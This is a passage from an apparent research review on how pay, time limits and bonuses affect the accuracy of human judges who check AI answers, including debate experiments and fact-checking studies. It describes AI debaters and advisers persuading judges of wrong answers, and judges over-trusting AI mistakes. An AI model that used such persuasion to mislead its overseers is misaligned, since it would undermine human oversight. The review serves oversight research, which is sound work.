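Matching pay to effort made the results worse. When the payment for each photograph was proportional to the number of faces in it, the score was 69.1. Workers could see the prices in advance and chose the best-paid photographs first. When the researchers offered a base payment of 4 cents, with the rest paid afterwards for each correctly labelled face, the score dropped to 59.5. The researchers suggest that workers didn't want to do much extra work for money they might not get. An accuracy bonus can therefore fail because judges doubt they will receive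 it, even on a task where effort helps.

Only one of the first methods tried, visible gold questions, raised the score. These are hidden test questions that show workers the correct answer and a score after they submit. Using them for about one item in five raised the average to 75.5. Adding a bonus for good scores worked no better than adding a warning about bad ones.

The best version reached 79.3. It showed each worker a running score, offered bonuses at different levels, and blocked anyone who failed three gold questions in a row and had a low enough average. Workers spent 168 seconds per photograph, compared with 183 under the ordinary method, so extra time cannot explain the improvement. The feedback probably taught workers how to draw the boxes and which faces they were missing, improving their skill as well as their motivation. Blocking could also have raised the average by removing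 the worst workers.

These results are less certain than the number of photographs suggests. Each method had its own group of workers, with only 24 people using the ordinary method, so a few unusually good or careless people could have moved the averages. The statistical tests also compared individual submissions, which makes differences between small groups of workers look more certain than they are.

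### A month's income for a right answer

Perhaps these bonuses were too small. In *Cognitive Biases*, Enke, Gneezy and colleagues offered 1,236 students in Nairobi either about $1.30 or about $130, more than the typical student's monthly income, for a right answer. The questions were well-known puzzles that most people get wrong. One asked for the probability that a woman with a positive mammogram has breast cancer, given that the disease is rare and the test is sometimes wrong. Others asked students to pick the cards that would test a rule, or to estimate a quantity after considering an irrelevant number.

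The students spent 39% longer on each question when they could win a large prize, an average of 72 seconds more, but their accuracy hardly changed in most of the tasks. On the abstract version of the probability problems, they spent well over two minutes longer, and the share of right answers fell from 11% to about 8%, a difference small enough to be chance.

The exception was the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with a tempting wrong answer, where higher stakes raised the share of right answers from 38% to about 48%. In one puzzle, a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together, and the bat costs 100 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10. Enke and colleagues point out that this wrong answer is relatively easy to disprove. If the ball costs 10, the bat costs 110, and the total is 120. In the mammogram problem, by contrast, a student who doesn't know how to combine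 the two pieces of information can check the arithmetic repeatedly and still be wrong.

Across the tasks, an extra minute was associated with only about one more percentage point of accuracy. The results rule out improvements of more than 3 or 4 points on the two most abstract tasks, but gains of 14 to 18 points remain possible on the versions of the probability and card problems with more familiar wording.

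Overconfidence may also have limited the effect, since a student who feels sure after three minutes has little reason to keep working. On the card problems and the Cognitive Reflection Test, students rated their confidence at 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, though they often gave wrong answers. Their confidence barely changed with the stakes.

Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students to predict the results. On average, these forecasters expected performance to be about 25% better with the large prize than with the ordinary one. People who design oversight studies may share this intuition and so expect too much from paying judges more.

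### Is checking an AI answer effort-responsive?

In all of these experiments, researchers could score the work against a right answer. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* cautions that the findings on pay may not carry over to studies without one. Oversight studies with an answer key can at least reward accuracy, but whether the reward helps depends on what the judge can do with more time.

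Suppose the AI writes that a treaty had 14 signatories and came into force in 1962, and Mina has the treaty in front of her. She can check each claim in turn. This is much like proofreading, since each extra minute lets her examine something she would otherwise have missed. A bonus should help until she has checked everything she can against the treaty.

Suppose the AI gives a judge a proof in a branch of mathematics she has never studied. She can reread it, as the transcribers could replay a clip, but she doesn't know enough to tell whether a theorem applies. Extra time may not improve her accuracy, and it may make her more confident if the proof is well written. Paying her more would mostly make her take longer to reach a verdict.

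Many AI answers fall between these cases. A long proof might contain both a misused theorem and a wrong sum, and Mina could catch the wrong sum by redoing it. How much extra effort helps therefore depends on the mistake as well as the subject. A judge can catch a mistake like the one in the bat-and-ball puzzle just by testing the answer, but has to know how to approach the question to catch one like the mistake in the mammogram problem.

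Whether careful judging improves accuracy also depends on what the study provides. If Ruth's primer explains why salt water freezes at a lower temperature than sugar water, judges who read it carefully have a good chance of rejecting the AI's answer. If the primer leaves this out and they can't search the web, reading carefully will not help most of them. Visible gold questions could also affect accuracy by teaching judges which kinds of argument tend to be wrong.

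A researcher who pilots an oversight task in the way that Ho and colleagues suggest should therefore analyze the results for each kind of question separately. If a bonus raises accuracy by ten percentage points on questions that judges can look up but has no effect on proofs they cannot follow, the average gain in a study with equal numbers of each will be five points, which doesn't match the effect on either kind.

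## Did early debate experiments fail because their judges skimmed?

In a debate, two AI systems, or people standing in for them, argue for different answers to a question, and a judge who knows less than they do decides which is right. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in 2018, hoping that lies are harder to defend than to refute.

The first tests of debate on hard reading questions found no benefit. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues gave judges one argument for each of two answers, and the arguments did not make them more accurate. Their follow-up, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022), added a round of counter-arguments, and judges again did about as well without the arguments as with them. Several studies from 2023 onwards found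 that debate does help. The judges in the single-turn study earned cents per verdict and had 90 seconds for each, so perhaps they barely read the arguments.

### Ninety seconds with a long story

The questions came from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Parrish and colleagues hired 14 experienced writers to read the texts and argue for either the right answer or a tempting wrong one. Each argument could have at most 500 characters and up to three short supporting quotations. Writers earned 10 cents each time their argument for a right answer persuaded a judge in a pilot group, and 50 cents for a wrong answer, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

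The main judges were 194 screened workers on Mechanical Turk. Employers had accepted at least 98% of their past work, over at least 5,000 tasks, and they had passed a reading test that 151 of 400 applicants failed.

A judge could read the question and both answers for as long as she liked. She then started a clock and had 90 seconds with the whole story, either alone, with snippets, or with both snippets and arguments. Clicking on a snippet took her to its place in the story. When the time ran out, the story and any snippets or arguments disappeared, and she had 30 seconds to choose an answer. She learned immediately whether she was right. Judges rotated through the three conditions, with different questions in each.

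| What judges saw | Median time | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Story only | 69 seconds | 68.0% |
| Story and snippets | 54 seconds | 73.3% |
| Story, snippets and arguments | 57 seconds | 71.7% |

The accuracy figures cover about half the questions, the ones with a wrong answer that had fooled hurried readers and that people who read the whole story had also found most tempting. The three conditions ranked in the same order on the other questions, where snippets helped but adding arguments to them did not.

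### What the pay rewarded

Judges received 15 cents per item, plus 40 cents if they were right. Parrish and colleagues chose a low base and a generous bonus to discourage guessing. In their example, a judge who takes 90 seconds per item and is right 65% of the time completes 40 items an hour and earns $16.40. If she guessed at the same pace, she would earn $14.00. Judging carefully therefore earns her an extra $2.40 an hour, or 6 cents an item.

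As in Mina's case, fast guessing would pay far better. A judge who clicked at random every five seconds would earn $252 an hour, until the tasks ran out or the study's catch trials (easy items that look like ordinary ones) exposed the guessing.

Even a judge with no further items to do had little reason to be thorough. The typical judge who was shown arguments finished with 33 seconds left. If her time was worth $12 an hour, those seconds were worth 11 cents, so using them would have paid only if they raised her accuracy by more than 27.5 percentage points.

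By the same reasoning, a judge should have guessed instead of starting the work. Working for 57 seconds rather than guessing in five raised her accuracy by about 22 points, which earned her 8.7 cents in bonuses but took time worth 17 cents. Yet most judges worked for about a minute and did much better than chance. Something besides the bonus must have motivated them, such as the fear of losing access to the work, the feedback after each verdict or a wish to be right. They had a financial reason to skim, but most of them evidently did not act on their financial reason to guess.

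### Signs of haste

The completion times are more suspicious. Two arguments at the 500-character limit total about 170 words, which take around 40 seconds to read at 240 words a minute. Judges who had the arguments took only three seconds longer than judges who had just the story and snippets. They must have skimmed the arguments, ignored them or read them instead of something else.

The last of these is quite possible. A judge can always search a 5,000-word story further, so one who read both arguments carefully may have searched the story less. If the arguments helped her about as much as the extra searching would have, her accuracy would stay the same even though she was trying hard.

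Parrish and colleagues also found that workers who spent longer on average were no more accurate. But like the pilot test that Ho and colleagues suggest, this compares different people, so it cannot show whether any one of them would be more accurate with more time. Suppose a quick reader would score 72% in 40 seconds and 80% in 80 seconds, while a slow reader would score 64% in 40 seconds and 72% in 80. If the quick reader stops after 40 seconds and the slow reader after 80, both score 72%. The data would then show no link between time and accuracy, although each reader would score eight points higher in 80 seconds than in 40.

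Parrish and colleagues found lasting differences between workers. Those who did well with the story alone also tended to do well when they had arguments (a correlation of 0.43).

The researchers also varied the time limit, which is a better test because the workers didn't choose it. A separate group of pilot judges started with 60 seconds per question. Some complained that this was too little time to read the arguments, so later rounds allowed 90 or 120 seconds. Accuracy hardly changed and was, if anything, slightly lower at 120 seconds than at 90. The longer limits helped most when judges had only the story to search.

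A longer limit helps only judges who were using all of the shorter one. Most judges in the main experiment stopped well before 90 seconds, so a 120-second limit would probably have made no difference to them. Parrish and colleagues acknowledge that even two minutes may have been too short, and that workers may have rushed just as much as they did with one. They thought this unlikely, because they would then have expected more variation between workers.

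The best evidence that skimming was not the whole explanation comes from a survey of 91 judges. Judges who said they had read the snippets were more accurate than those who said they had not, but judges who said they had read the arguments were no more accurate than those who had ignored them. If the arguments were useful and haste was the only obstacle, the judges who read them should have done better.

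Some judges also had a good reason to ignore the arguments. Twenty-one of the 91 said they had distrusted the arguments from the start or given up on them after finding them too misleading. Half of the arguments did support a wrong answer, so ignoring them was not necessarily lazy. But the survey relied on what people remembered and admitted, and it went only to workers who had completed at least ten tasks in each condition, so the least committed workers probably never received it.

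### Two studies in which debate helped

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) also used hard questions from QuALITY. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies, in which they questioned a single adviser who argued for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer the other half.

The 19 participants, all employees of New York University at the time, served as both debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debate team and six belonged to the research team. Judges earned an hourly wage regardless of their score, and could ask questions and extend a debate for as many rounds as they wanted. They could not read the story and saw only the arguments and the passages that debaters quoted.

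Judges also competed on a leaderboard. Their score for each debate was

log₂(p) − 0.05t

where p is the probability they finally gave to the right answer and t is the number of times they chose to continue. A judge who asked for two more rounds and ended up 90% sure of the right answer would score −0.25. The best possible score was zero, and answering "50%" at the start scored −1. The penalty for continuing was there to make judges stop when another round would teach them little.

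Judges often continued despite losing 0.05 points for each extra round. Debates between people brought them closer to the right answer by an average of 0.09 points per round, which more than made up for the penalty. When people acted as single advisers, the gain was only 0.01, yet judges continued for an average of four rounds. They would have scored better by flipping a coin at the start. This is roughly what one would expect from conscientious people paid by the hour, who lose no money by taking longer.

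In the same study, when GPT-4, then a leading language model, did the arguing, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies. Debate was no better than a single adviser, even though the judges had the same pay and as much time as they wanted. GPT-4 quoted less than half as much of the story per round as the human debaters did, and it often repeated itself. The mix of participants changed somewhat during the study, but the comparison still suggests that patient judges gain little from debates between weak debaters.

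A year later, Khan, Hughes and colleagues got good results from AI debaters in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). They used GPT-4-Turbo, a newer model, and selected the most persuasive of 16 drafts for each argument. Human judges were right 88% of the time after reading a debate, 78% with a single adviser, and 60% with only the question and the two possible answers.

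These judges had much more preparation than the ones on Mechanical Turk. The researchers recruited 30 fluent English speakers through Pareto, a company that finds workers by referral, and paid them $35 an hour throughout. They practised on 24 easier questions in the first week and saw the right answers, then judged 24 harder questions in the second week without seeing the answers.

Khan and colleagues then removed anyone in the bottom quarter for agreement with the other judges and anyone who wrote poor explanations, which left 21 people. They didn't select judges by accuracy because they wanted a method that would work without known answers, but they later found that accuracy would have ranked the recruits similarly. The remaining judges spent one or two paid hours on a game that trains people to state their confidence accurately. In the main test, they had four weeks to judge 47 questions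 and had to explain every verdict in writing.

Over the whole project, judges spent more than a thousand hours on 6,476 verdicts, an average of at least nine minutes each, or about $5.40 at the hourly rate. Debate verdicts in the main test were 88% accurate. In the single-turn study, verdicts made with arguments took about a minute each, cost about 44 cents and were 72% accurate.

### Everything changed at once

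It would be tempting to conclude that the extra five dollars bought the extra 16 points. The table shows why this doesn't follow.

| | Parrish and colleagues (single-turn) | Michael and colleagues | Khan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 194 screened online workers | 19 people, mostly experienced debaters | 21 of 30 recruits |
| Training | Feedback after each verdict | Feedback after each debate | Two weeks of practice and screening, then a confidence game |
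| Pay | 15 cents per item, plus 40 cents if right | Hourly, whatever the score | $35 an hour |
| Time | 90 seconds | As many rounds as the judge wanted | At least nine minutes on average |
| Access to the story | All of it, for 90 seconds | Quotations only | Quotations only |
| Debaters | Paid writers, one argument each | People who answered each other | GPT-4-Turbo, three rounds |
| Compared with | Story, with or without snippets | Single adviser | Single adviser, or no help |
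| Accuracy with debate | About 72% | 84% | 88% |

The two later studies also measured debate against a different baseline, comparing two opposing experts with a single expert who misleads the judge half the time. The single-turn study tested whether arguments helped judges who already had a searchable story with the best passages marked, which is a harder baseline to improve on. Debate could therefore work better than a single expert without helping judges who already have good quotations.

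One result from Khan and colleagues suggests that skimming does not fully explain the failures. When GPT-4-Turbo also served as the judge, it was more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, because the arguments made the wrong answers more convincing. The human judges in the single-turn study showed a similar pattern. Haste cannot explain the model's result, since a language model has no hourly earnings to protect.

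Michael and colleagues attributed the earlier failures to differences from their own debates. In theirs, a claim could always face another round of criticism, which discouraged debaters from lying, and judges could ask about anything that puzzled them. Their judges also had to rely on the debaters because they couldn't see the story. The earlier judges could skim it, and may have learned more that way than by reading the arguments.

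The results from Khan and colleagues cast some doubt on the first two reasons. Their debates always lasted three rounds, and judges who could question the debaters were no more accurate than judges who only read a finished transcript. Access to the story remains a plausible reason. If it is correct, judges ignored the arguments because they had something better to read, and a larger bonus might have led them to search the story harder without making the arguments seem any more useful.

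### The studies of 2025 and 2026

More recent experiments have returned to online workers, with longer time limits. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked people to judge factual claims about COVID-19. They selected 34 people with mainstream views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates on Prolific, a website that recruits research participants. Sessions took about 11 minutes, and judges had to justify their verdicts in writing. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a conversation with a single adviser.

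These judges were clearly paying some attention. In 140 sessions, a judge started with the right answer and an adviser argued for the wrong one. The judge switched about half the time, and someone who wasn't reading would have had no reason to. But judges who switched may still have checked very little of what the adviser told them, even in eleven minutes of reading. Accepting a fluent argument without testing it is a typical form of weak satisficing.

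Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, recruited about 690 people on Prolific. They kept 507 after dropping those who failed an attention check or finished very quickly, and removing some others at random to balance the groups. Each person judged a question about a technology or scientific discovery, such as supersonic aircraft, before and after reading what the AI wrote about it.

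Among the 92 people who answered a question before and after reading a debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched to the right answer and four switched away from it. Among the 80 who questioned a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while their average confidence rose by 16 points.

The two groups also earned different amounts, averaging £16.93 an hour for the debate and £11.48 for the single adviser, because the researchers adjusted pay during the study as they learned how long the tasks took. If better pay made people try harder, it could explain some of debate's apparent advantage. But studies on Prolific usually pay a fixed sum per submission, so a high hourly figure can also mean that people finished sooner than the researchers expected.

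Two other groups read a debate and answered again before discussing the question with others. Accuracy rose by 11 points in the group that earned £17.50 an hour and by less than four points in the group that earned £10.40. Together with the 16-point rise at £16.93, these results look like an effect of pay, but each group had only about a hundred people, so the differences could be chance. Carro and colleagues also did not assign pay at random.

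### How much could skimming explain?

Better-paid judges still make careless mistakes. Michael and colleagues found that the judge had missed a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of the wrong debate verdicts, and had stopped after a single round in 25%. They suggested that a stronger incentive to be right might fix the early stopping. Khan and colleagues blamed inattention for 25% of the errors in their debates, and the honest debater's poor choice of quotations for 67%. A single error could have several causes.

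Errors involving inattention made up about 6% of all debate verdicts in the first study and 3% in the second, so perfect attention would have raised accuracy by a few percentage points at most. The share could be much larger among workers paid by the item, but nobody checked their errors for inattention.

Skimming can explain why the arguments didn't help in the single-turn study only if it also reduced judges' accuracy more when they had arguments than when they didn't. A judge who hurries through everything will do worse in all three conditions, and the differences between them might not change. Skimming may well have done more harm in the condition with arguments, where judges had the most to read. The three-second difference in median times fits this, but the survey doesn't, because judges who said they had read the arguments gained nothing from them.

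Most of the haste was also imposed on the judges. The typical judge left 33 seconds unused, and a bigger bonus might have persuaded her to use them. If those seconds had raised her accuracy as fast as the 57 before them, it would have reached about 84%, the same as in the debates at New York University. That assumption is generous, because accuracy usually rises more slowly as time goes on. The same assumption would put judges with only the story and snippets at about 89%, so the arguments would still have looked useless.

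Judges in the single-turn study spent far less time than later judges, who took nine minutes or more, because the researchers gave them only 90 seconds. Reading a 5,000-word story takes about 20 minutes, so no bonus could have enabled a judge to finish it within the limit. The study therefore measured what people can do under severe time pressure, and its result would probably have been similar if every judge had used the full 90 seconds.

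Skimming probably contributed to the result, but weak arguments, access to the story and a demanding comparison could have produced it even if the judges had read carefully. Parrish and colleagues published their 2,944 arguments, so researchers could test this more directly. They could give the arguments to judges who earn an hourly wage, have no time limit and cannot see the story, and give a similar group only the snippets. If the arguments still didn't help, low effort would be a poor explanation for the original result.

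## Do accuracy bonuses make judges of AI output more accurate?

The most direct way to test whether judges are holding back is to pay some of them more for being right. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) did this at Google DeepMind with people who checked facts in AI-written text, as reported in *Human-AI Complementarity*. Judges who could double their hourly pay by being accurate worked more slowly but were not clearly more accurate.

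### Double pay for 80% accuracy

The sentences came from answers that Gemini, Google's chatbot, gave users. Specially trained fact-checkers supplied the correct verdicts. The judges, recruited through Prolific, could research each sentence online before rating it. An AI fact-checker had already rated the same sentences, and the results below cover the 280 for which it had the lowest confidence. It rated 60.5% of those correctly.

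Some judges worked alone, some saw search results and quotations that the AI had found, and others also saw its reasoning and verdict. In each case, the researchers paid one group by the hour and offered a separate group a bonus of an hour's pay on top. To earn it, a judge had to rate at least six sentences and get at least 80% of them right.

| Help from the AI | Accuracy without the bonus | Change with the bonus | Likely range of the change |
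|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3% | Up 1.6 points | 3 points lower to 8 higher |
| Search results and quotations | 73.3% | Down 0.9 points | 7 points lower to 4 higher |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdict | 69.8% | Down slightly | 8 points lower to 4 higher |

The last column is calculated from the standard errors that Jain and colleagues reported. For judges without help, they estimated the effect of the bonus at 0.132 in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of right to wrong verdicts), with a standard error of 0.128. Going 1.96 standard errors in each direction gives a range from −0.119 to 0.383. Starting from an accuracy of 67.3%, that range corresponds to 64.6% to 75.1%.

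The p-value of 0.302 therefore doesn't show that the bonus was useless. A gain of eight points would have been larger than the six-point gain from the best form of AI help.

The average effect across the three comparisons is almost exactly zero, give or take about three points. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because only the unassisted bonus group worked at the same time as its comparison group. The two assisted bonus groups worked a week later than theirs, so a change in who was online could have hidden an effect.

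The only sign of improvement was on the sentences that the AI got wrong, where unassisted judges scored 61.4% without the bonus and 67.1% with it (p = .049). These judges never saw the AI's verdict, so its mistakes only identify sentences that were harder for people too. Perhaps the bonus got judges to persist with difficult sentences. But the likely range runs from no effect to about 14 points, and a p-value just under .05 isn't very convincing when it is one of several comparisons. The overall figures also imply that accuracy on the remaining sentences fell from 71% to about 70%.

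Judges still trusted the AI too much when they were offered a bonus. Without a bonus, judges who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were right about 86% of the time when the AI was right, but only about 45% of the time when it was wrong. Judges working alone were right on 61% of the sentences the AI got wrong. With the bonus, the gap between assisted and unassisted judges on those sentences was at least as large.

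The AI's search results and quotations raised accuracy by 6 points among judges without the bonus (p = .023) and by 3.5 points among judges with it (p = .348). That difference is well within what chance would produce, so the experiment doesn't show that the bonus made the AI's help less useful. Jain and colleagues suggest that their assistant may not help better raters, whether they are better through skill or motivation. This is plausible, since a judge who is trying hard may find the same web pages herself.

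Judges without a bonus had other reasons to work carefully. They earned an hourly wage, and their instructions explained why fact-checking AI matters and told them to put quality before quantity. If these measures worked, the bonus had less room to increase effort than it would have had among workers paid per task.

### What an 80% threshold pays for

A threshold bonus pays a judge only if she reaches the threshold, rather than paying a fixed amount for each correct verdict. Her chance of reaching it depends on how many sentences she rates as well as how carefully she rates them. The table shows that chance for judges of different accuracy, assuming all the sentences are equally hard.

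| Sentences rated | Right verdicts needed | Chance at 50% accuracy | Chance at 68% accuracy | Chance at 78% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 5 | 11% | 38% | 61% |
| 9 | 8 | 2% | 16% | 38% |
| 10 | 8 | 5% | 33% | 62% |
| 14 | 12 | 1% | 13% | 38% |

Judges without the bonus rated about 14 sentences an hour. At that pace, a judge with 68% accuracy has a 13% chance of earning the bonus. If she rates only six sentences, her chance rises to 38%, even if the extra time doesn't make her more accurate, because a high score by luck is more likely over six sentences than over 14. Her hourly wage is the same either way.

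The judges' slower pace is therefore poor evidence that they were more careful. Some may have slowed down because they saw that giving a few good verdicts was safer than giving many. Others may have spent the extra time checking, which would also have been sensible, since judging six sentences at 78% accuracy would give them a 61% chance of earning the bonus.

Because a judge can only get a whole number of verdicts right, the chance of reaching the 80% needed for the bonus changes unevenly with the number of sentences rated. A judge with 68% accuracy has a 16% chance of earning the bonus after nine sentences and about twice that after ten, since both require eight right verdicts. Few judges would work this out, but more may have noticed that 80% was well above their usual accuracy and stopped thinking about the bonus. Ho and colleagues similarly found that a target of 100% did not clearly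 improve proofreading.

A judge who could improve a lot had a fair amount to gain from the bonus. Raising her accuracy from 68% to 78% over 14 sentences would increase her chance of earning it by 25 percentage points. At an hourly rate of $15, that increase would be worth $3.76, or about $2.70 for each extra right verdict. Mina, who earns $9 an hour, would work carefully for $1.00. But a judge who could only improve from 68% to 70% would raise her chance from 13% to 16%, which is hardly worth an hour of greater concentration.

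These chances are approximate. The judges also rated some sentences outside the set of 280, which were probably a little easier, so their real chances may have been higher. The strongest incentive would still have gone to people who were already close to 80%.

### A bonus that nobody earned

*Confirmation bias* describes an earlier test, in which Recchia and colleagues found that offering people a bonus made them no more accurate and no better at judging how sure to be of their answers. The 192 participants used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, to help them answer four two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone received £18.16, and the researchers told a randomly chosen half that they could earn another £6.

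But the £6 bonus rewarded participants' strategies for questioning the AI, not their correct answers. The researchers wanted to know which strategies work best, so they gave GPT-3.5 a transcript of each participant's conversation and told it to imitate the strategy on 72 new questions. GPT-3.5 normally answered 75% of these correctly, and a participant earned the bonus if the imitation raised this by at least 10 percentage points. The best transcript raised it to 84.9%, so nobody earned the bonus.

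A participant could have answered all four questions correctly and received nothing. She also could not tell during the task whether her questioning was any good. The experiment shows that a distant and uncertain reward did not change people's verdicts, but it provides little evidence about the effect of paying them for accuracy.

Paying for accuracy could have discouraged checking in this set-up. GPT-3.5's direct answer was right for three of each participant's four questions, and participants knew that it was usually right. They answered 71% of questions correctly after talking to it, but would have scored 75% by always accepting its direct answer. A judge who wanted to earn the most should therefore have accepted every direct answer without checking.

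In a second study, Recchia and colleagues did pay for right answers. Freelancers saw an answer from GPT-4, a stronger model, and researched each question online for about 20 minutes. The first wave of 67 people earned $17.50 per question. The second wave of 39 earned the same, plus $15 for each right answer on 45 of the 48 questions. Among those given only GPT-4's answer, accuracy was 74% in both waves. Among those also given a list of AI-written research suggestions, it was 72% in the first wave and 75% in the second.

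Recchia and colleagues did not assign the two pay rates at random, and they changed the instructions between waves. People in the second wave no longer had to fill spare time by checking more of the AI's claims, which could have offset some of the bonus's benefit. Even with nearly double the pay for a right answer, neither group scored above 75%, the score they would have got by accepting GPT-4's answer every time.

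### Paying judges to admit doubt

A bonus can also change which questions judges are willing to answer. In the two-turn debate study by Parrish and colleagues, judges used a slider to show which answer they favoured and how strongly, and could abstain by leaving it in the middle. The researchers selected the better half of 32 freelancers as judges and gave them up to five minutes per judgement, compared with 90 seconds in the single-turn study.

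In the first two rounds, judges were more confident than Parrish and colleagues had expected. The researchers then made the payment terms harsher. The payments, in cents, were as follows.

| Judge's response | First terms, if right | First terms, if wrong | Harsher terms, if right | Harsher terms, if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully confident | 60 | −60 | 45 | −55 |
| Moderately confident | 45 | −30 | 40 | −33 |
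| Slightly confident | 30 | −5 | 35 | −17 |
| Abstains | 15 | 15 | 20 | 20 |

Suppose a judge thinks she has a probability p of being right. Under the first terms, a slightly confident answer earns her 30p − 5(1 − p) cents on average, or 35p − 5, which is more than the 15 cents for abstaining if p is above 57%. Under the harsher terms, the same answer earns 52p − 17 cents on average, which is more than the 20 cents for abstaining only if p is above 71%. A fully confident answer pays best when p is above 67% under the first terms and above 81% under the harsher ones.

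Judges responded to the payments as one would expect. Each made a judgement, then another after five more minutes, during which those in the argument condition were given counter-arguments.

| What judges saw | Abstained, first terms | Abstained, harsher terms | Accuracy when they answered, first terms | Accuracy when they answered, harsher terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and snippets, first judgement | 8.0% | 23.0% | 81% | 82% |
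| The same, second judgement | 7.7% | 19.6% | 81% | 83% |
| Story, snippets and arguments, first judgement | 6.8% | 26.1% | 78% | 82% |
| The same with counter-arguments, second judgement | 7.1% | 22.0% | 78% | 83% |

Abstentions roughly tripled, but accuracy on the questions judges did answer showed no reliable change. It was between one and five points higher, which could be chance with only 16 judges. Abstaining more should raise this figure somewhat even if nobody tries harder, as long as judges know which of their answers are doubtful. They seem to have had some idea, since under the harsher terms they gave about ten fewer right answers and five fewer wrong ones per 100 questions, so about two-thirds of the missing answers would have been right.

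The harsher terms did not give judges more reason to read carefully. A judge who is right 82% of the time and always fully confident earns an average of 38 cents per question under the first terms and 27 cents under the harsher ones. If she abstains without reading anything, she earns 15 cents under the first terms and 20 cents under the harsher ones. Reading therefore earns her an extra 23 cents under the first terms but only 7 cents under the harsher ones. Some of the extra abstentions may have come from judges who gave up sooner, rather than those who looked harder and remained unsure.

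Parrish and colleagues also changed the terms between rounds instead of assigning them at random. They told judges about the change, reminded them that abstaining was far better than answering wrongly, and reassured them that they would not lose the work if they abstained often. Several judges had said in a survey that they disliked looking indecisive or thought they were supposed to pick an answer, so the instructions may have increased abstention as much as the money did.

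### When higher stakes reduced over-reliance

Other researchers have found that money does make people less willing to accept an AI's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) treats accepting AI advice as a choice between strategies. A person can rely on the AI, which takes no effort but sometimes gives a wrong answer, or engage with the task by solving it alone or checking the AI's answer. People choose whichever strategy seems to offer the best balance of effort and benefit. If so, they should rely on the AI less when checking gets easier or when a right answer is worth more.

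Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, put a similar idea into a formula. A person who only wants the best outcome for herself accepts the AI's answer whenever

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ ÷ (γ + β)

where P(AI) is the chance that the AI is right, P(H) is the chance that she would be right by working it out, λ is the cost of her effort, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. Suppose it costs Mina 20 cents' worth of time to work out an answer, and she earns 40 cents for being right with no penalty for being wrong. The last term is then 0.5, so she accepts the AI's answer unless she would be right at least 50 percentage points more often. If the reward were $4, a five-point advantage would be enough. This is the earlier condition for a worthwhile bonus, with Δa as her advantage over the AI.

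Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their version with mazes. Each maze had one starting point and four possible exits, and a simulated AI suggested which exit was the real one. The hardest mazes were grids of 50 by 50 squares, and tracing the route took a lot of effort. Some participants saw only the suggested exit. Others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, so they could spot a mistake by checking whether the line went through a wall.

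In the experiment on pay, 114 people solved hard mazes with the AI's help. They earned 1 cent per right answer in one half of the task and 50 cents in the other, in random order. They accepted the AI's wrong suggestions less often at 50 cents. The estimated difference was 0.93 (likely range 0.41 to 1.46). If this is in log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong suggestion were about two and a half times as high at 1 cent as at 50 cents.

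This is good evidence that people can choose to check more, but the design favoured a large effect. The researchers showed each participant both rates because people judge payments by comparison, as the workers in Yin and colleagues' picture puzzles seem to have done. The effect might be smaller if each person saw only one rate, or if the two rates were 20 and 50 cents.

People need little incentive to do a check that takes a few seconds. Highlighting the route had an estimated effect on over-reliance of 2.47, more than twice the effect of multiplying the reward by 50.

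*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports three larger experiments on pay, each with over 800 people. The researchers asked about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a football team's uniform, because the AI they chose almost always got these wrong. Participants could always decline to answer. Some, chosen at random, gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, with no gain or loss for declining. The others received the same payment whatever they answered. The table shows the share of questions that people answered correctly.

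| Experiment | With AI advice, no stakes | With AI advice, 10-cent stakes | Without AI, no stakes | Without AI, 10-cent stakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment rule shown once | 10% | 17% | 28% | 33% |
| Reminder before every question | 11% | 16% | 28% | 27% |
| Reminder, and advice shown automatically | 7% | 14% | 27% | 27% |

Small financial stakes clearly helped people who had AI advice. In the two experiments where people could choose whether to see the advice, those with money at stake asked for it slightly less often (on 4.9 of the six questions instead of 5.4 in one, and 4.5 instead of 5.3 in the other). But the stakes closed only about a third of the gap between people with bad advice and people with no advice.

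Without AI, the stakes raised accuracy in one experiment and made no difference in the other two. This makes sense if people either remembered a film or didn't. People can't recall a detail they never noticed by trying harder, although trying harder can help them resist a bad suggestion. The researchers did not record whether participants looked up the answers, so some of the improvement may have come from web searches.

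Having money at stake also made people somewhat more willing to say they didn't know. The share of questions that people with AI advice declined to answer rose from 2% to 8% in one experiment and from 1% to 7% in another, but barely changed in the third. Unlike the change of terms in the debate study, this comparison was randomised. Even with money at stake, people with AI advice answered over 90% of the questions and got most of them wrong.

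### Relying less without being right more often

People can rely on an AI much less without becoming much more accurate. Holstein and colleagues showed 180 people distorted pictures, each with an AI's guess at what it contained and the AI's confidence rating. For each picture, participants could accept the guess or classify it themselves. One group earned 6 pence per right answer. A second earned 3 pence per right answer, plus another 3 if they had classified the picture themselves. A third earned 3 pence per right answer, plus another 6 if they had classified the picture themselves and the AI's confidence was low.

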